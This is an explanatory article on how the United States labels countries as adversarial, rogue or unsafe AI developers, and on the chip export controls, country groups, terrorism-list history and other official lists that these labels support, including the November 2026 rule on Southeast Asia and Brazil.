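# Designating countries as unsafe or rogue AI developers, and the export controls this justifies

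## What it means to call a country an unsafe AI developer

On 16 November 2026 the United States named Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as places with a higher-than-normal risk that advanced AI chips would reach buyers it has barred, mainly Chinese companies. Most exporters now need a government licence to send such chips there. The US government has not published its reasons for each country, according to *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, an explainer from the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

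The decision is one example of a wider practice in which governments and commentators describe other countries as adversaries, rogue actors, careless developers or unreliable keepers of AI technology, and use the description to justify restrictions on them. These restrictions include licence requirements and outright bans, and some proposals involve the use of force. Most of the American measures concern computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces these measures, though CNA reports that the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council wrote the November rule.

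People use "unsafe" to make four separate claims about a country that develops AI, and evidence for one claim often does not support the others.

### Four claims

The adversary claim holds that a country's government is hostile and would use AI against others. The American case against China is the standard example. When BIS introduced its first broad chip controls in October 2022, it said China could use the chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses, as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) repeated the military reason. Supporting such a claim requires evidence about what a state's armed forces buy, how its police use AI, and whether the work of civilian laboratories reaches either. How carefully Chinese companies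 test their models is barely relevant. If anything, the worry grows as the laboratories get better, because an army has more use for a reliable system than for an erratic one.

The safety claim is that a country's laboratories are careless, or that their models are dangerous, whatever the government intends. Someone might allege, for instance, that a country's laboratories release models that can help design a pathogen and never test for this ability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reckless development from malicious development, but does not sort countries by either. The evidence for a safety claim would be test results, security practices and accident records, compared with the same evidence for developers elsewhere. A bad score for one country's model means little until somebody has run the same test on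 its rivals. A judgment about a whole country can also hide differences between the laboratories that train the models, since even two in the same city may behave quite differently.

The November decision rests on the claim of diversion, that a country lets restricted chips or compute reach someone barred from them. The evidence for this claim comes from customs work, such as shipping records, inspections and prosecutions. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from genuine Nvidia servers to dummy machines, so that the real ones could go on to China unnoticed. The indictment accuses particular people, and judging a whole country also requires some idea of how often diversion happens there and what the authorities do about it. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast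 Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says that most reported cases of the last two years passed through Southeast Asia. His statement covers only the cases that came to light, and it doesn't explain Brazil, which is outside the region.

A gap between where chips are sold and where they operate is weaker evidence of smuggling than it looks, because ordinary invoicing can also produce one. Nvidia booked 22% of its revenue from chip sales to Singapore, while only 1% of the chips operate there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, replied that most of these chips go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. Until November, it was also legal for Chinese firms to rent American chips in foreign data centres, a practice Washington now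 wants to stop.

The last claim is non-compliance, meaning that a country rejects or breaks an agreement on AI. Suppose a group of states agreed to cap the size of training runs, and one of them built a hidden data centre to exceed the cap. The evidence would be the text of the agreement and some means of checking compliance, such as satellite imagery of data centres, which Sastry and colleagues suggest. A state that never signed the agreement has not broken it, however unwelcome its refusal. Turning away American inspectors does not breach an AI agreement either, but under a 2022 policy that Mondaq summarises, BIS automatically considers blacklisting companies when their government blocks its checks on where goods ended up.

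None of the four implies another. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government responded to the November decision by calling the country a "trusted international business hub" that does not condone companies evading other states' laws. Even if Washington were right about leaking chips, that would not mean that Singapore is hostile or that its engineers are careless. A country's laboratories may also be cautious or reckless whether its government is hostile or friendly.

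The diversion claim against Singapore, however, depends on the adversary claim against China. Leaked chips count as a danger only because whoever receives them is barred from having them, so anyone who rejects the claim against China has little reason to worry about diversion through Singapore.

### Official acts and looser labels

A designation here means an official act that puts a country in a category with legal consequences, such as the November decision. The Secretary of Commerce may add further countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

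An older and more consequential category is Country Group D:5, the export-control list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Membership strongly affects who can buy AI chips, but it is not a judgment about a country's AI development. After the White House lifted its arms embargo on Cambodia in October 2025, BIS (2026) removed the country from the list as a "conforming change", which required no evidence that Cambodia's AI developers had become safer or had ever been unsafe.

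Politicians' statements have no such legal effect, and they tend to blend the claims. Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the November rule as closing dangerous loopholes that China had exploited for years. China is not among the five countries the rule names as diversion risks.

Commentators and companies add their own labels. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's note, describes the rule as aimed at "foreign adversaries". American law has a separate list for that category, and the test in this rule is whether a company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) calls the same places "Prohibited Countries", although BIS considers licences for some of them. Exporters read notes like these for guidance, so the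 labels may well lead a nervous seller to refuse a sale that the law allows.

### How export controls work

An export control requires a government licence before an item can be sent to a particular destination or user, or for a particular use. For example, a company might need a licence to ship a rack of Nvidia servers to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

Whether the controls apply depends first on the item and then on its destination. Regulators classify goods by technical specification, and the controls apply only above certain levels of performance. Before November, the licence requirement for advanced AI chips covered about 40 countries by Legal 500's count. Malaysia was not one of them, but it is now covered. The same controls apply to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country, so they still cover a server that changes hands in Johor.

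The end user is whoever finally receives the goods. If the Johor operator belonged to a Chinese parent company, the seller needed a licence long before November 2026, because American rules depend on where a firm or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026), BIS confirmed in May that this rule, which dates from 2023, still applies to such firms anywhere in the world. An American-owned operator in the same industrial park is exempt from the new Malaysian requirement, provided the exporter files reports.

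End use is what the buyer does with the goods. The new concern is remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains this as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware. BIS previously advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. It now requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre in any country if the exporter knows that the centre rents a large enough amount of compute to Chinese companies.

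Exports that require a licence can still go ahead if officials approve the application, and the chance of approval depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. A presumption of approval makes approval the default, and case-by-case review has no declared default. A&O Shearman reports that applications for D:5 countries mostly face a presumption of denial. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that applications for the five newly named countries get case-by-case review, in which officials also consider how effective the country's own export controls are. A private company's application can therefore suffer because its government's customs service is weak.

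The export policy for a country can change while its designation stays the same. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department moved two fairly advanced chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to case-by-case review for China (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026), but China remained in Country Group D:5. The practical effect of a designation therefore depends on the review policy and on which licences officials grant.

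### Why the controls fall on chips

Developers need three technical inputs to make an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. They also need skilled people, but free societies are rightly reluctant to restrict who can hire them. Sastry and colleagues give the fullest argument for controlling AI development through compute, based on four of its properties.

Large concentrations of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and needs an expensive building, permits and a power connection. Compute is also excludable, so whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict an encryption method called RSA and failed. Trained models are nearly as hard to control, because a thief or a download site can spread copies, and running one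 copy takes far less compute than training the model did.

Compute is also countable. The American measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. About 1,500 such chips have a combined TPP of 12 million, the level above which the November rule restricts renting to Chinese firms. The fourth property is that very few companies can make the chips.

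This argument is strong, but it has some weaknesses that its proponents mostly concede. Satellite images may show a data centre but not what runs inside it. Some dangerous models, particularly narrow ones built for a single purpose, need little compute. Better algorithms also let developers do more with fewer chips, which is why the Chinese company DeepSeek caused such alarm in January 2025 when it released a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 that used a fraction of the compute. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis published soon afterwards by the research firm Rhodium Group, argued that efficiency complements large-scale compute rather than replacing it, because richer developers adopt the same techniques and build bigger models. That seems right about who leads, but it is less reassuring to anyone who fears a particular capability, because a developer that reaches it second still has it.

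Excludability is also limited because it belongs to whoever possesses the chip, and Sastry and colleagues observe that most AI development takes place on rented chips. A government that controls only shipments leaves the data centre's owner to decide who can use the chips, and the November rule is an attempt to regain that control.

A limit on chips also doesn't fit all four claims equally well. It reduces how much a country can build, which fairly directly addresses the claim that the country is an adversary, but it doesn't make a careless laboratory more careful.

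### Who holds the choke points

No single country controls the chip supply chain. American companies dominate design. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in the figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, and Anews still described it as the market leader in November 2026. Manufacturing is mostly in Taiwan, where TSMC held about 90% of contract production of the most advanced chips in 2020. South Korea's Samsung made the rest. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. These shares are several years old, and the exact numbers will have changed.

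Memory is another chokepoint. In early 2025, Rhodium Group found that the AI processors of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, relied entirely on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, though Huawei had had months of warning to stockpile it. American and Japanese firms supply much of the remaining factory equipment.

The United States influences the foreign links in this chain partly through diplomacy and partly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Under the November rule, a chip factory anywhere may need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless their designer has suitable standing with BIS. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify for one of the two kinds of standing, so the rule can restrict firms from a friendly country that nobody has accused of wrongdoing.

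Allies do not always cooperate fully with export controls. As of early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands had declined to stop their companies from servicing chipmaking machines already installed in Chinese factories. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was using older equipment of this kind to make AI chips about as advanced as those TSMC and Samsung made before switching to ASML's newest machines. According to press reports citing anonymous sources, 40% of these chips were usable, up from 20% a year earlier.

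## The rogue-state label before AI

"Rogue state" is a term of American foreign policy after the Cold War, but the idea that some governments are outlaws is older. Robert Litwak, a scholar who once worked for the National Security Council, traced talk of "pariah" and "outlaw" states to the 1970s, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. In July 1985, President Ronald Reagan said the United States would not tolerate attacks from outlaw states run by "the strangest collection of misfits, loony tunes, and squalid criminals" since the Third Reich. *Post–cold War Policy*, an encyclopedia entry from American Foreign Relations, quotes the speech but credits the Clinton administration with developing the concept.

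Bill Clinton was the first president to use "rogue state" officially, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, when he warned an audience in Brussels about missiles from countries such as Iran and Libya. His national security adviser, Anthony Lake, set out the doctrine in *Confronting Backlash States* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1994). Lake described Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya as regimes that resisted a worldwide trend towards democracy, free markets and civilised conduct, and accused them of choosing to stay outside the family of democratic nations while assaulting its values. He argued that the United States should contain these regimes and eventually transform them. Iran and Iraq worried him most because both defied efforts to stop the spread of banned weapons and both border the Persian Gulf. The second reason concerns geography rather than conduct, and it matters only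 because of American interests in the region.

Calling a country a rogue state is mainly a claim that it is an adversary. The speaker usually also accuses its government of breaking international norms, but Litwak (2008) points out that the term has no formal standing in international law.

The rogue-state label had no agreed criteria. Hoyt (2000) lists the usual accusations as sponsoring terrorism, abusing human rights and seeking weapons of mass destruction. O'Sullivan (2000) leaves out human rights and adds opposition to Israel's existence and vilification of the United States. Lists of rogue states also varied. Within weeks of Lake's article, Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the United Nations, gave a list that included Sudan and Serbia. Hoyt counts seven states, including Sudan and Syria but not Serbia. O'Sullivan calls Cuba's inclusion odd, and Litwak notes that Cuba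 had no programme to build weapons of mass destruction.

The category was also useful in American domestic politics. After 1990, American strategy required forces large enough to win two wars at once, each on the scale of Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq. MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998) argued that the threat from rogue states had given the military a successful rationale for its annual budgets. That is a fair point about incentives, but it doesn't show that the threat was invented, and Iraq had in fact invaded Kuwait.

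In June 2000 Albright, by then secretary of state, announced that her department would speak of "states of concern" instead of "rogue states". A Hoover Institution commentator saw the change as another concession to dictatorships, like paying one of them not to export missile technology. But the new phrase changed no country's legal status, and it did not last. In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush described Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil". The word "axis" suggested an alliance, although Iraq and Iran had fought each other for most of the 1980s.

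The term "rogue state" is still in use despite its two replacements. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of State (2026) reposted an announcement of new sanctions on Cuba that called the country "a rogue state".

### The terrorism list

The closest legal category to "rogue state" is "state sponsor of terrorism". The United States has kept a list of such states since 1979, and all five of Lake's regimes have been on it. Unlike the rogue label, the list has a written test. The secretary of state may list a government that has "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism", a phrase that appears in three statutes.

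The test is looser than it looks because none of the three statutes defines international terrorism, as the Congressional Research Service's *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism* (2021) explains. A fourth law, which requires an annual report to Congress, defines it as premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants by subnational groups or clandestine agents, involving the citizens or territory of more than one country. In 2004 Congress expanded what counts as support under one of the statutes to include knowingly letting terrorists use a country's territory for training, fundraising or transit. The test does not cover governments that repress their own citizens or build nuclear weapons for their own armies, although both feature in speeches about rogue states.

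Listing brings four kinds of sanction:

- limits on American foreign aid;
- a ban on arms exports and sales;
- licensing controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses;
- financial and other restrictions.

The last group is broad. Anadolu Agency's *What Syria's removal from US terrorism list means* mentions that the United States had to oppose World Bank loans to Syria and that Syria lost its immunity from lawsuits in American courts.

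At first, the 1979 export control law only required the government to notify Congress before it approved certain sales worth more than $7 million. By 1989, Congress had removed the threshold, and every controlled export to a listed country needed a licence, with an implied presumption of denial. The president can still waive the sanctions case by case, after consulting or notifying Congress.

A government can leave the list in two ways. The president may certify that the government's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, that it does not support terrorism and that it has promised not to in future. Otherwise, the president may certify that the government has not supported terrorism for the past six months and has made the same promise, and must then wait 45 days before removing it. Congress can block this second kind of removal by joint resolution, but the president can veto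 the resolution.

In practice the wait has usually been much longer, and several governments have come back.

| Country | Years on the list |
|---|---|
| Iraq | 1979–1982, 1990–2004 |
| Libya | 1979–2006 |
| South Yemen | 1979–1990 |
| Syria | 1979–2026 |
| Cuba | 1982–2015, 2021 to the present |
| Iran | 1984 to the present |
| North Korea | 1988–2008, 2017 to the present |
| Sudan | 1993–2020 |

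Only Cuba, Iran and North Korea are on the list now. South Yemen came off it because it merged with North Yemen.

Libya's case comes closest to how the US list of state sponsors of terrorism is supposed to work. Muammar Gaddafi's government had supported many militant groups. It was still in power when the United States took Libya off the list in 2006, and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, cited its continued commitment to renouncing terrorism. Even so, the Senate passed a resolution urging the president not to receive a Libyan ambassador without an understanding that Libya would settle outstanding claims, including those of families of people killed in the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103.

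The United States put North Korea on its list of state sponsors of terrorism after the 1987 bombing of a South Korean airliner. Two decades later, the State Department knew of no terrorist act that North Korea had sponsored since the bombing. But the country stayed on the list until 2008, when Bush removed it as part of negotiations to dismantle its nuclear weapons programme. The talks failed to end the programme, and the Trump administration restored the designation in 2017. The statutory test alone does not easily explain why North Korea stayed on the list so long or why Bush removed it. The US government seems to have used the listing as leverage in the dispute over nuclear weapons.

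Cuba's record is even harder to reconcile with a factual test. In Just Security's *The Pretext Behind the Trump Administration Labeling Cuba a State Sponsor* (2026), a former official who ran the State Department office responsible for the list from 2008 to 2018 says he thinks the original decision was defensible, because in 1982 Cuba was arming and training guerrillas in Latin America and Africa. By the 2000s Cuba was hosting peace talks for some of them, and the Obama administration took it off the list in 2015.

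The first Trump administration put Cuba back on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism days before leaving office in January 2021. Its stated reason was Cuba's refusal to extradite ten leaders of the ELN, a Colombian guerrilla group, who had gone to Havana for peace talks. Colombia suspended its arrest warrants for them in 2022, but Cuba stayed on the list. Joe Biden began the removal process six days before his term ended, and Donald Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office.

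The former official concludes that the US list of state sponsors of terrorism has become "a partisan struggle". His office ran the list when Cuba came off it, so he is partly defending his own work. The current administration also says Cuba arms violent radicals and hosts hostile intelligence operations. But the dates support him, because Cuba's conduct can hardly have changed between Biden's certification on 14 January 2025 and Trump's reversal on 20 January.

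Syria's removal from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism in August 2026 followed a real change of government, since rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, credited the new government with steps to distance Syria from terrorism. But *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites three sources who said Syria also agreed during the removal talks to cut its imports of Russian oil drastically, though those imports have nothing to do with sponsoring terrorism.

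Strategic convenience can also work in a country's favour, as it did for Iraq. The Reagan administration removed Iraq from the list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1982, during its war with Iran, apparently without consulting Congress. Iraq returned to the list after invading Kuwait and left it for good after the American invasion of 2003.

### Whether rogue states behave differently

The policy rests on the assumption that rogue states will be unusually aggressive towards other countries. In *Rhetoric versus Reality* (2005), the political scientists Caprioli and Trumbore noted that this assumption had become central to American foreign and defence policy, yet nobody had tested it more than ten years after Lake's article.

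A fair test of whether rogue states are aggressive is difficult to design. If researchers take Washington's list and count each country's conflicts, they will include conflicts with the United States that may have put the country on the list. A strong correlation could then mean that rogue states are aggressive, or only that Washington applies the label to governments it is already fighting. Researchers need a way to identify rogue states that does not depend on American opinion or on the conflicts they want to predict.

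Caprioli and Trumbore's *Identifying 'Rogue' States and Testing their Interstate Conflict Behavior* (2003) defines rogue states by how governments treat their own people, combining measures of gender equality, ethnic discrimination and state repression. Their *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001* (2006) develops the idea and contrasts it with the American focus on terrorism and banned weapons. By their definition, a close friend of the United States can score worse than a hostile government.

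The two researchers also needed a better measure of aggression than the number of disputes, which treats attacker and victim alike. They built a dataset recording which side first used violent force in militarised disputes between states from 1980 to 2001, as Trumbore (2008) describes on his research page. The distinction matters for claims about rogue states because a state surrounded by enemies may be in many disputes without starting the violence in any of them.

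Mitchell and Trumbore's later paper, *Rogue states and territorial disputes*, provides the clearest evidence that domestic conduct predicts trouble abroad. They used two datasets of territorial claims, in which one state demands land that another holds, and examined pairs of countries with a realistic chance of conflict. The higher a country's rogue score, the more likely it was to make a claim against the other. Claims were also more likely when both governments behaved badly, as measured by the lower of their two scores. The chance of a claim rose by as much as 500%.

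An increase of 500% is a large effect, and it gives some support to the intuition that governments which break norms at home also challenge their neighbours. But it only makes an event six times as likely, so a chance of one in a thousand would rise to six in a thousand. A territorial claim may also remain a diplomatic quarrel for decades. Above all, the finding concerns a graded score based on human rights, whereas American officials put countries either inside or outside a category and chose them mostly for other reasons. Anyone using this evidence to defend the official label would first have to change which countries it covers.

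### The category as a policy tool

Even if every country on Lake's list deserved its place, it might still be a mistake to put them in one category. Litwak's main objection, as the Wilson Center reported it, was that the label pushes the government into "a one-size-fits-all strategy" towards countries that have different politics and where the United States has different aims. He also thought the label damaged relations with allies.

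The objection is that once officials have told the public that a regime is unacceptable, they can isolate it without explanation, while any bargain looks like appeasement. They can expect reactions like the Hoover commentator's complaint in 2000 about "one break after another" for dictatorships. North Korea's removal from the terrorism list drew a similar response. One senator wanted the Bush administration first to certify progress on weapons proliferation, counterfeit dollars, drug trafficking, the abduction of Japanese and South Korean citizens, and prisoners missing since the Korean War. The proposal failed, but it shows how a designation made for one reason can become tied to other grievances against the country.

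Litwak may have overstated how much the label constrains policy. The United States bargained with Libya and North Korea, though it invaded Iraq, so a president who wants a deal can evidently get one. The label seems to make a deal politically harder to reach and easier for a successor to undo. That weakens the offer, because a government has less reason to change its conduct if the next president may put it back on the list anyway.

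Supporters of the label reply that the countries it covers have earned it. The Washington Examiner's *Rogue Rage*, a hostile review of Litwak's work, rejects his suggestion that the label owes more to America's view of itself than to what North Korea, Iraq and Iran do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the threats are imaginary, but a weaker one to Litwak's point about strategy, since three governments can all be dangerous and still need different handling.

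The label is easier to defend as a signal. The Washington Institute's *Classifying Evil* argues that words such as "rogue" and "outlaw" help to mobilise democratic publics against states that seek weapons of mass destruction and sponsor terrorism. It also argues that Bush's language alerted other countries to the danger and drew attention to how such regimes help one another. A democracy needs to explain to voters why it is spending money or accepting risk, and a short, memorable word can do this better than a long intelligence assessment. A shared name could also help allies to act together if they accept the American judgment. The wide opposition to the invasion of Iraq, including from France and Germany, suggests that the name does little to unite allies who reject that judgment.

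There is better evidence that a formal designation influences private companies. Washington ended its comprehensive sanctions on Syria in July 2025, but The Straits Times reports that banks and investors remained wary because the terrorism listing still exposed them to legal risk. The listing continued to deter most firms for a year after the US government had decided it wanted investment in Syria, though Mastercard announced in May 2026 that it was preparing to support card payments there.

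Signals of this kind can also prepare the public for war. The former official writing for Just Security notes that the Trump administration and its allies in Congress repeatedly called Iran the world's leading state sponsor of terrorism in the months before the American strikes of February 2026. This timing doesn't prove that the label made the strikes possible. He accepts that the label was accurate for Iran, but he objects that officials now use the same words about Cuba, where he thinks they are false, and he fears a similar build-up there.

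A government that calls another country a rogue state also decides which countries belong in that category, and it can add or remove a country for reasons unrelated to the conduct the category is supposed to describe. Both are also true of the labels that governments now give to countries developing AI.

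## The official lists and how a country gets on them

The United States has no official list of unsafe AI developers. In recent years, officials and Congress have instead attached rules about AI chips, investment and data to older lists of countries, mostly written with weapons, espionage or sanctions in mind. For example, an arms embargo on Belarus is part of the reason a company in Minsk cannot easily buy Nvidia's best processors.

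Seven lists matter most. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts the world's countries into groups for export control, including Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. *Determination of foreign adversaries*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), lists the "foreign adversaries". The rules on investment and on personal data each have their own list of "countries of concern", and defence law has a list of "covered nations". The lists have similar names but differ in who writes them, which countries are on them and how a country gets off. The country groups and foreign adversaries below are as of August 2026.

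| List | Authority and who decides | Criterion | Members | Consequence for AI | Way off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country Group D:1 | Export Control Reform Act (2018); BIS | National security concern | About two dozen, including China, Russia, Vietnam and Cambodia | Licence for advanced chips | BIS amends its table |
| Country Group D:4 | Same act; BIS | Missile proliferation concern | About 20, including China, Iran, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia | Licence for advanced chips, with some exemptions | BIS amends its table |
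| Country Group D:5 | Same act; BIS follows the State Department's embargo list | US arms embargo | Asia and the Middle East: China, North Korea, Burma, Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Syria and Lebanon; Europe: Russia and Belarus; Africa: Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Eritrea, Somalia, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo; the Americas: Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Haiti | Licence for advanced chips, including for companies headquartered there that operate abroad | The State Department lifts the embargo, then BIS amends its table |
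| Foreign adversary | Executive Order 13873 (2019); secretary of commerce | Conduct significantly adverse to US national security or to Americans' safety | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Nicolás Maduro as a person | Commerce can block technology deals, including deals for AI | The secretary amends the list |
| Country of concern (investment) | Executive Order 14105 (2023); president | Use of sensitive technology for military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber purposes | China | Americans must report some AI investments and may not make others | The president amends the order |
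| Country of concern (data) | Executive Order 14117 (2024); attorney general, with State and Commerce | Adverse conduct, plus a risk of exploiting Americans' data | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, as issued in 2025 | Limits on transfers of large personal datasets, which can feed AI systems | The attorney general amends the rule |
| Covered nation | Defence procurement law; Congress | None stated | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Limits on defence purchases; a 2024 law on foreign-controlled apps uses the same four countries | Congress amends the law |

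Most of these lists are based on the adversary claim, and none is based on the safety claim. D:4 concerns the spread of missiles, and the arms embargoes behind D:5 were imposed for a mix of reasons.

### How the country groups work

Exporters use the BIS country groups mainly to check whether a licence exception applies, meaning a standing permission to ship certain goods without applying for a licence, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*. BIS created the groups for a narrower purpose than controlling AI, but now also uses them to decide whether an advanced chip needs a licence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for such chips worldwide, but no administration ever enforced it. The November 2026 rule repealed it and restored the earlier requirements for D:1,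 D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The standard for membership is loose. BIS's *Amendments to Country Groups for Russia and Yemen* says only that the groups should reflect current national security and foreign policy, including the aim of preventing the spread of weapons. D:1, the national security group, still largely follows Cold War divisions and includes Kyrgyzstan, Moldova and Mongolia, which few people would consider threats to American AI.

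Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which are both trying to become centres of AI computing, are in D:4 because of concern about missiles. The United Arab Emirates used to be in D:4 too, but by August 2026 it no longer appeared in any D group, and BIS's table allowed approved Emirati entities to use one of the licence exceptions. Israel is also in D:4, but BIS's 2023 chip rules exempted it because it also belongs to a second, more trusted group. An AI company therefore cannot learn its position from one column of the table.

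D:5 matters most for AI, because the headquarters rule, which applies to companies wherever they operate, covers only D:5 countries and Macau. BIS leaves the choice of countries in this group to the State Department, whose embargo list prevails if it differs from BIS's table, according to a note to the table. The State Department may impose an embargo because the United Nations has done so, because a government supports terrorism, or because arms sales would conflict with American foreign policy.

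This is how Haiti and the Central African Republic ended up in the same category as China. Neither has a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains models near the limit of what is possible. The United Nations imposed an arms embargo on the Central African Republic in 2013, during a civil war, and it also restricts arms for Haiti, where gangs control much of the capital. The war and the gangs are sensible reasons not to send rifles to either country, but they have little to do with how anyone there would use a graphics processor.

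The consequences for AI are nevertheless written into law. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the limit in the November rule on renting out compute equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre in Paris that rented more than that to a Haitian company would need a licence, just as it would for a Chinese company. No Haitian company is likely to want so much compute, so the mistake, if it is one, has little effect for now.

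The number of D groups a country belongs to is a poor measure of danger. Venezuela is in all five, along with Belarus, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Russia. China is the main target of the chip controls and has by far the strongest AI industry of these countries, but it is in only four groups because BIS does not list it as a nuclear concern.

### Cambodia's way in and out

Cambodia's case shows that D:5 membership can be only loosely related to a country's conduct. BIS added Cambodia to the group in December 2021, citing growing Chinese military influence, corruption and human rights abuses. The Chinese military influence is somewhat relevant to chips, since a government close to China's army might pass technology on to it.

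The official reason for ending the embargo was different. It was Cambodia's "diligent pursuit of peace and security" (quoted in Starr, 2026, *US lifts arms embargo on Cambodia*), and the White House announced the decision on the day that President Trump oversaw a peace accord between Cambodia and Thailand. That reason does not answer the complaints of 2021, because a country can pursue peace with Thailand while remaining corrupt and close to China.

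Cambodia remains in Group D:1, as Geopolitechs' *Cambodia being removed from EAR Group D:5 and the Geopolitics in it* (2026) points out, and Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* (2026) warns exporters that many transactions will still require a licence. Exporting advanced chips to Phnom Penh still requires one. But a Cambodian company renting compute in, say, Japan is no longer restricted merely because its headquarters are in Cambodia.

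### Foreign adversaries and countries of concern

The term "foreign adversary" began in one order about technology, although it sounds as if it covers all of American policy. In May 2019, Trump declared a national emergency over foreign threats to American information and communications systems. His order named no country. In January 2021, the Commerce Department named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and, as an individual, the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (Houck, 2021, *Commerce Identifies Five Countries and One Individual as "Foreign Adversaries"*).

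To add a government, the secretary of commerce must find "a long-term pattern or serious instances" of conduct significantly adverse to American national security or to the security and safety of Americans. The regulation lists the National Security Strategy, the intelligence agencies' threat assessments and the national cyber strategy among the sources for this judgment. A change to the list takes effect as soon as the government publishes it, and nobody has a right to be notified or to comment beforehand. The secretary can therefore act quickly in a crisis, but could also add a country before anyone outside the government has tested the evidence.

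Designation allows the Commerce Department to review, restrict or block transactions in technology that an adversary's companies supply, but does not ban anything by itself. The department used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian security firm Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. Under the regulation, the finding applies only for the purposes of the 2019 order and rules made under it, but lawmakers have reused the list in other laws, such as Louisiana's restrictions on land purchases.

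The investment list addresses AI more directly. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) describes how President Biden used emergency economic powers in August 2023 to respond to certain countries' progress in products critical for military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber-enabled capabilities. He selected the semiconductor, quantum technology and AI sectors. Of all the official criteria, this one comes closest to covering what a country does with AI, but it does not cover how carefully developers build it.

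The current rules cover only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. They took effect in January 2025. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the department received about 100 notifications of investments in the first 21 months. Congress put the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) of December 2025. Congress chose the countries itself, adding Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, for as long as Maduro was in charge, Venezuela.

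Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) predicts that the longer list will have little effect on American investment, because sanctions and other rules already restrict investment in the new countries. A proposed change to the treatment of AI could matter more, mostly for China. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to ban American investment in the development of any "super intelligence" in the listed countries, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Existing rules ban an AI investment only if the system passes a threshold of computing power or has certain uses.

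The phrase "super intelligence" is misleading to anyone who knows it as a term for machines far cleverer than people. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains in a footnote that, under another of Trump's executive orders, officials now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The ban would therefore apply to ordinary AI companies. It is still a proposal, and comments are due by 7 December 2026.

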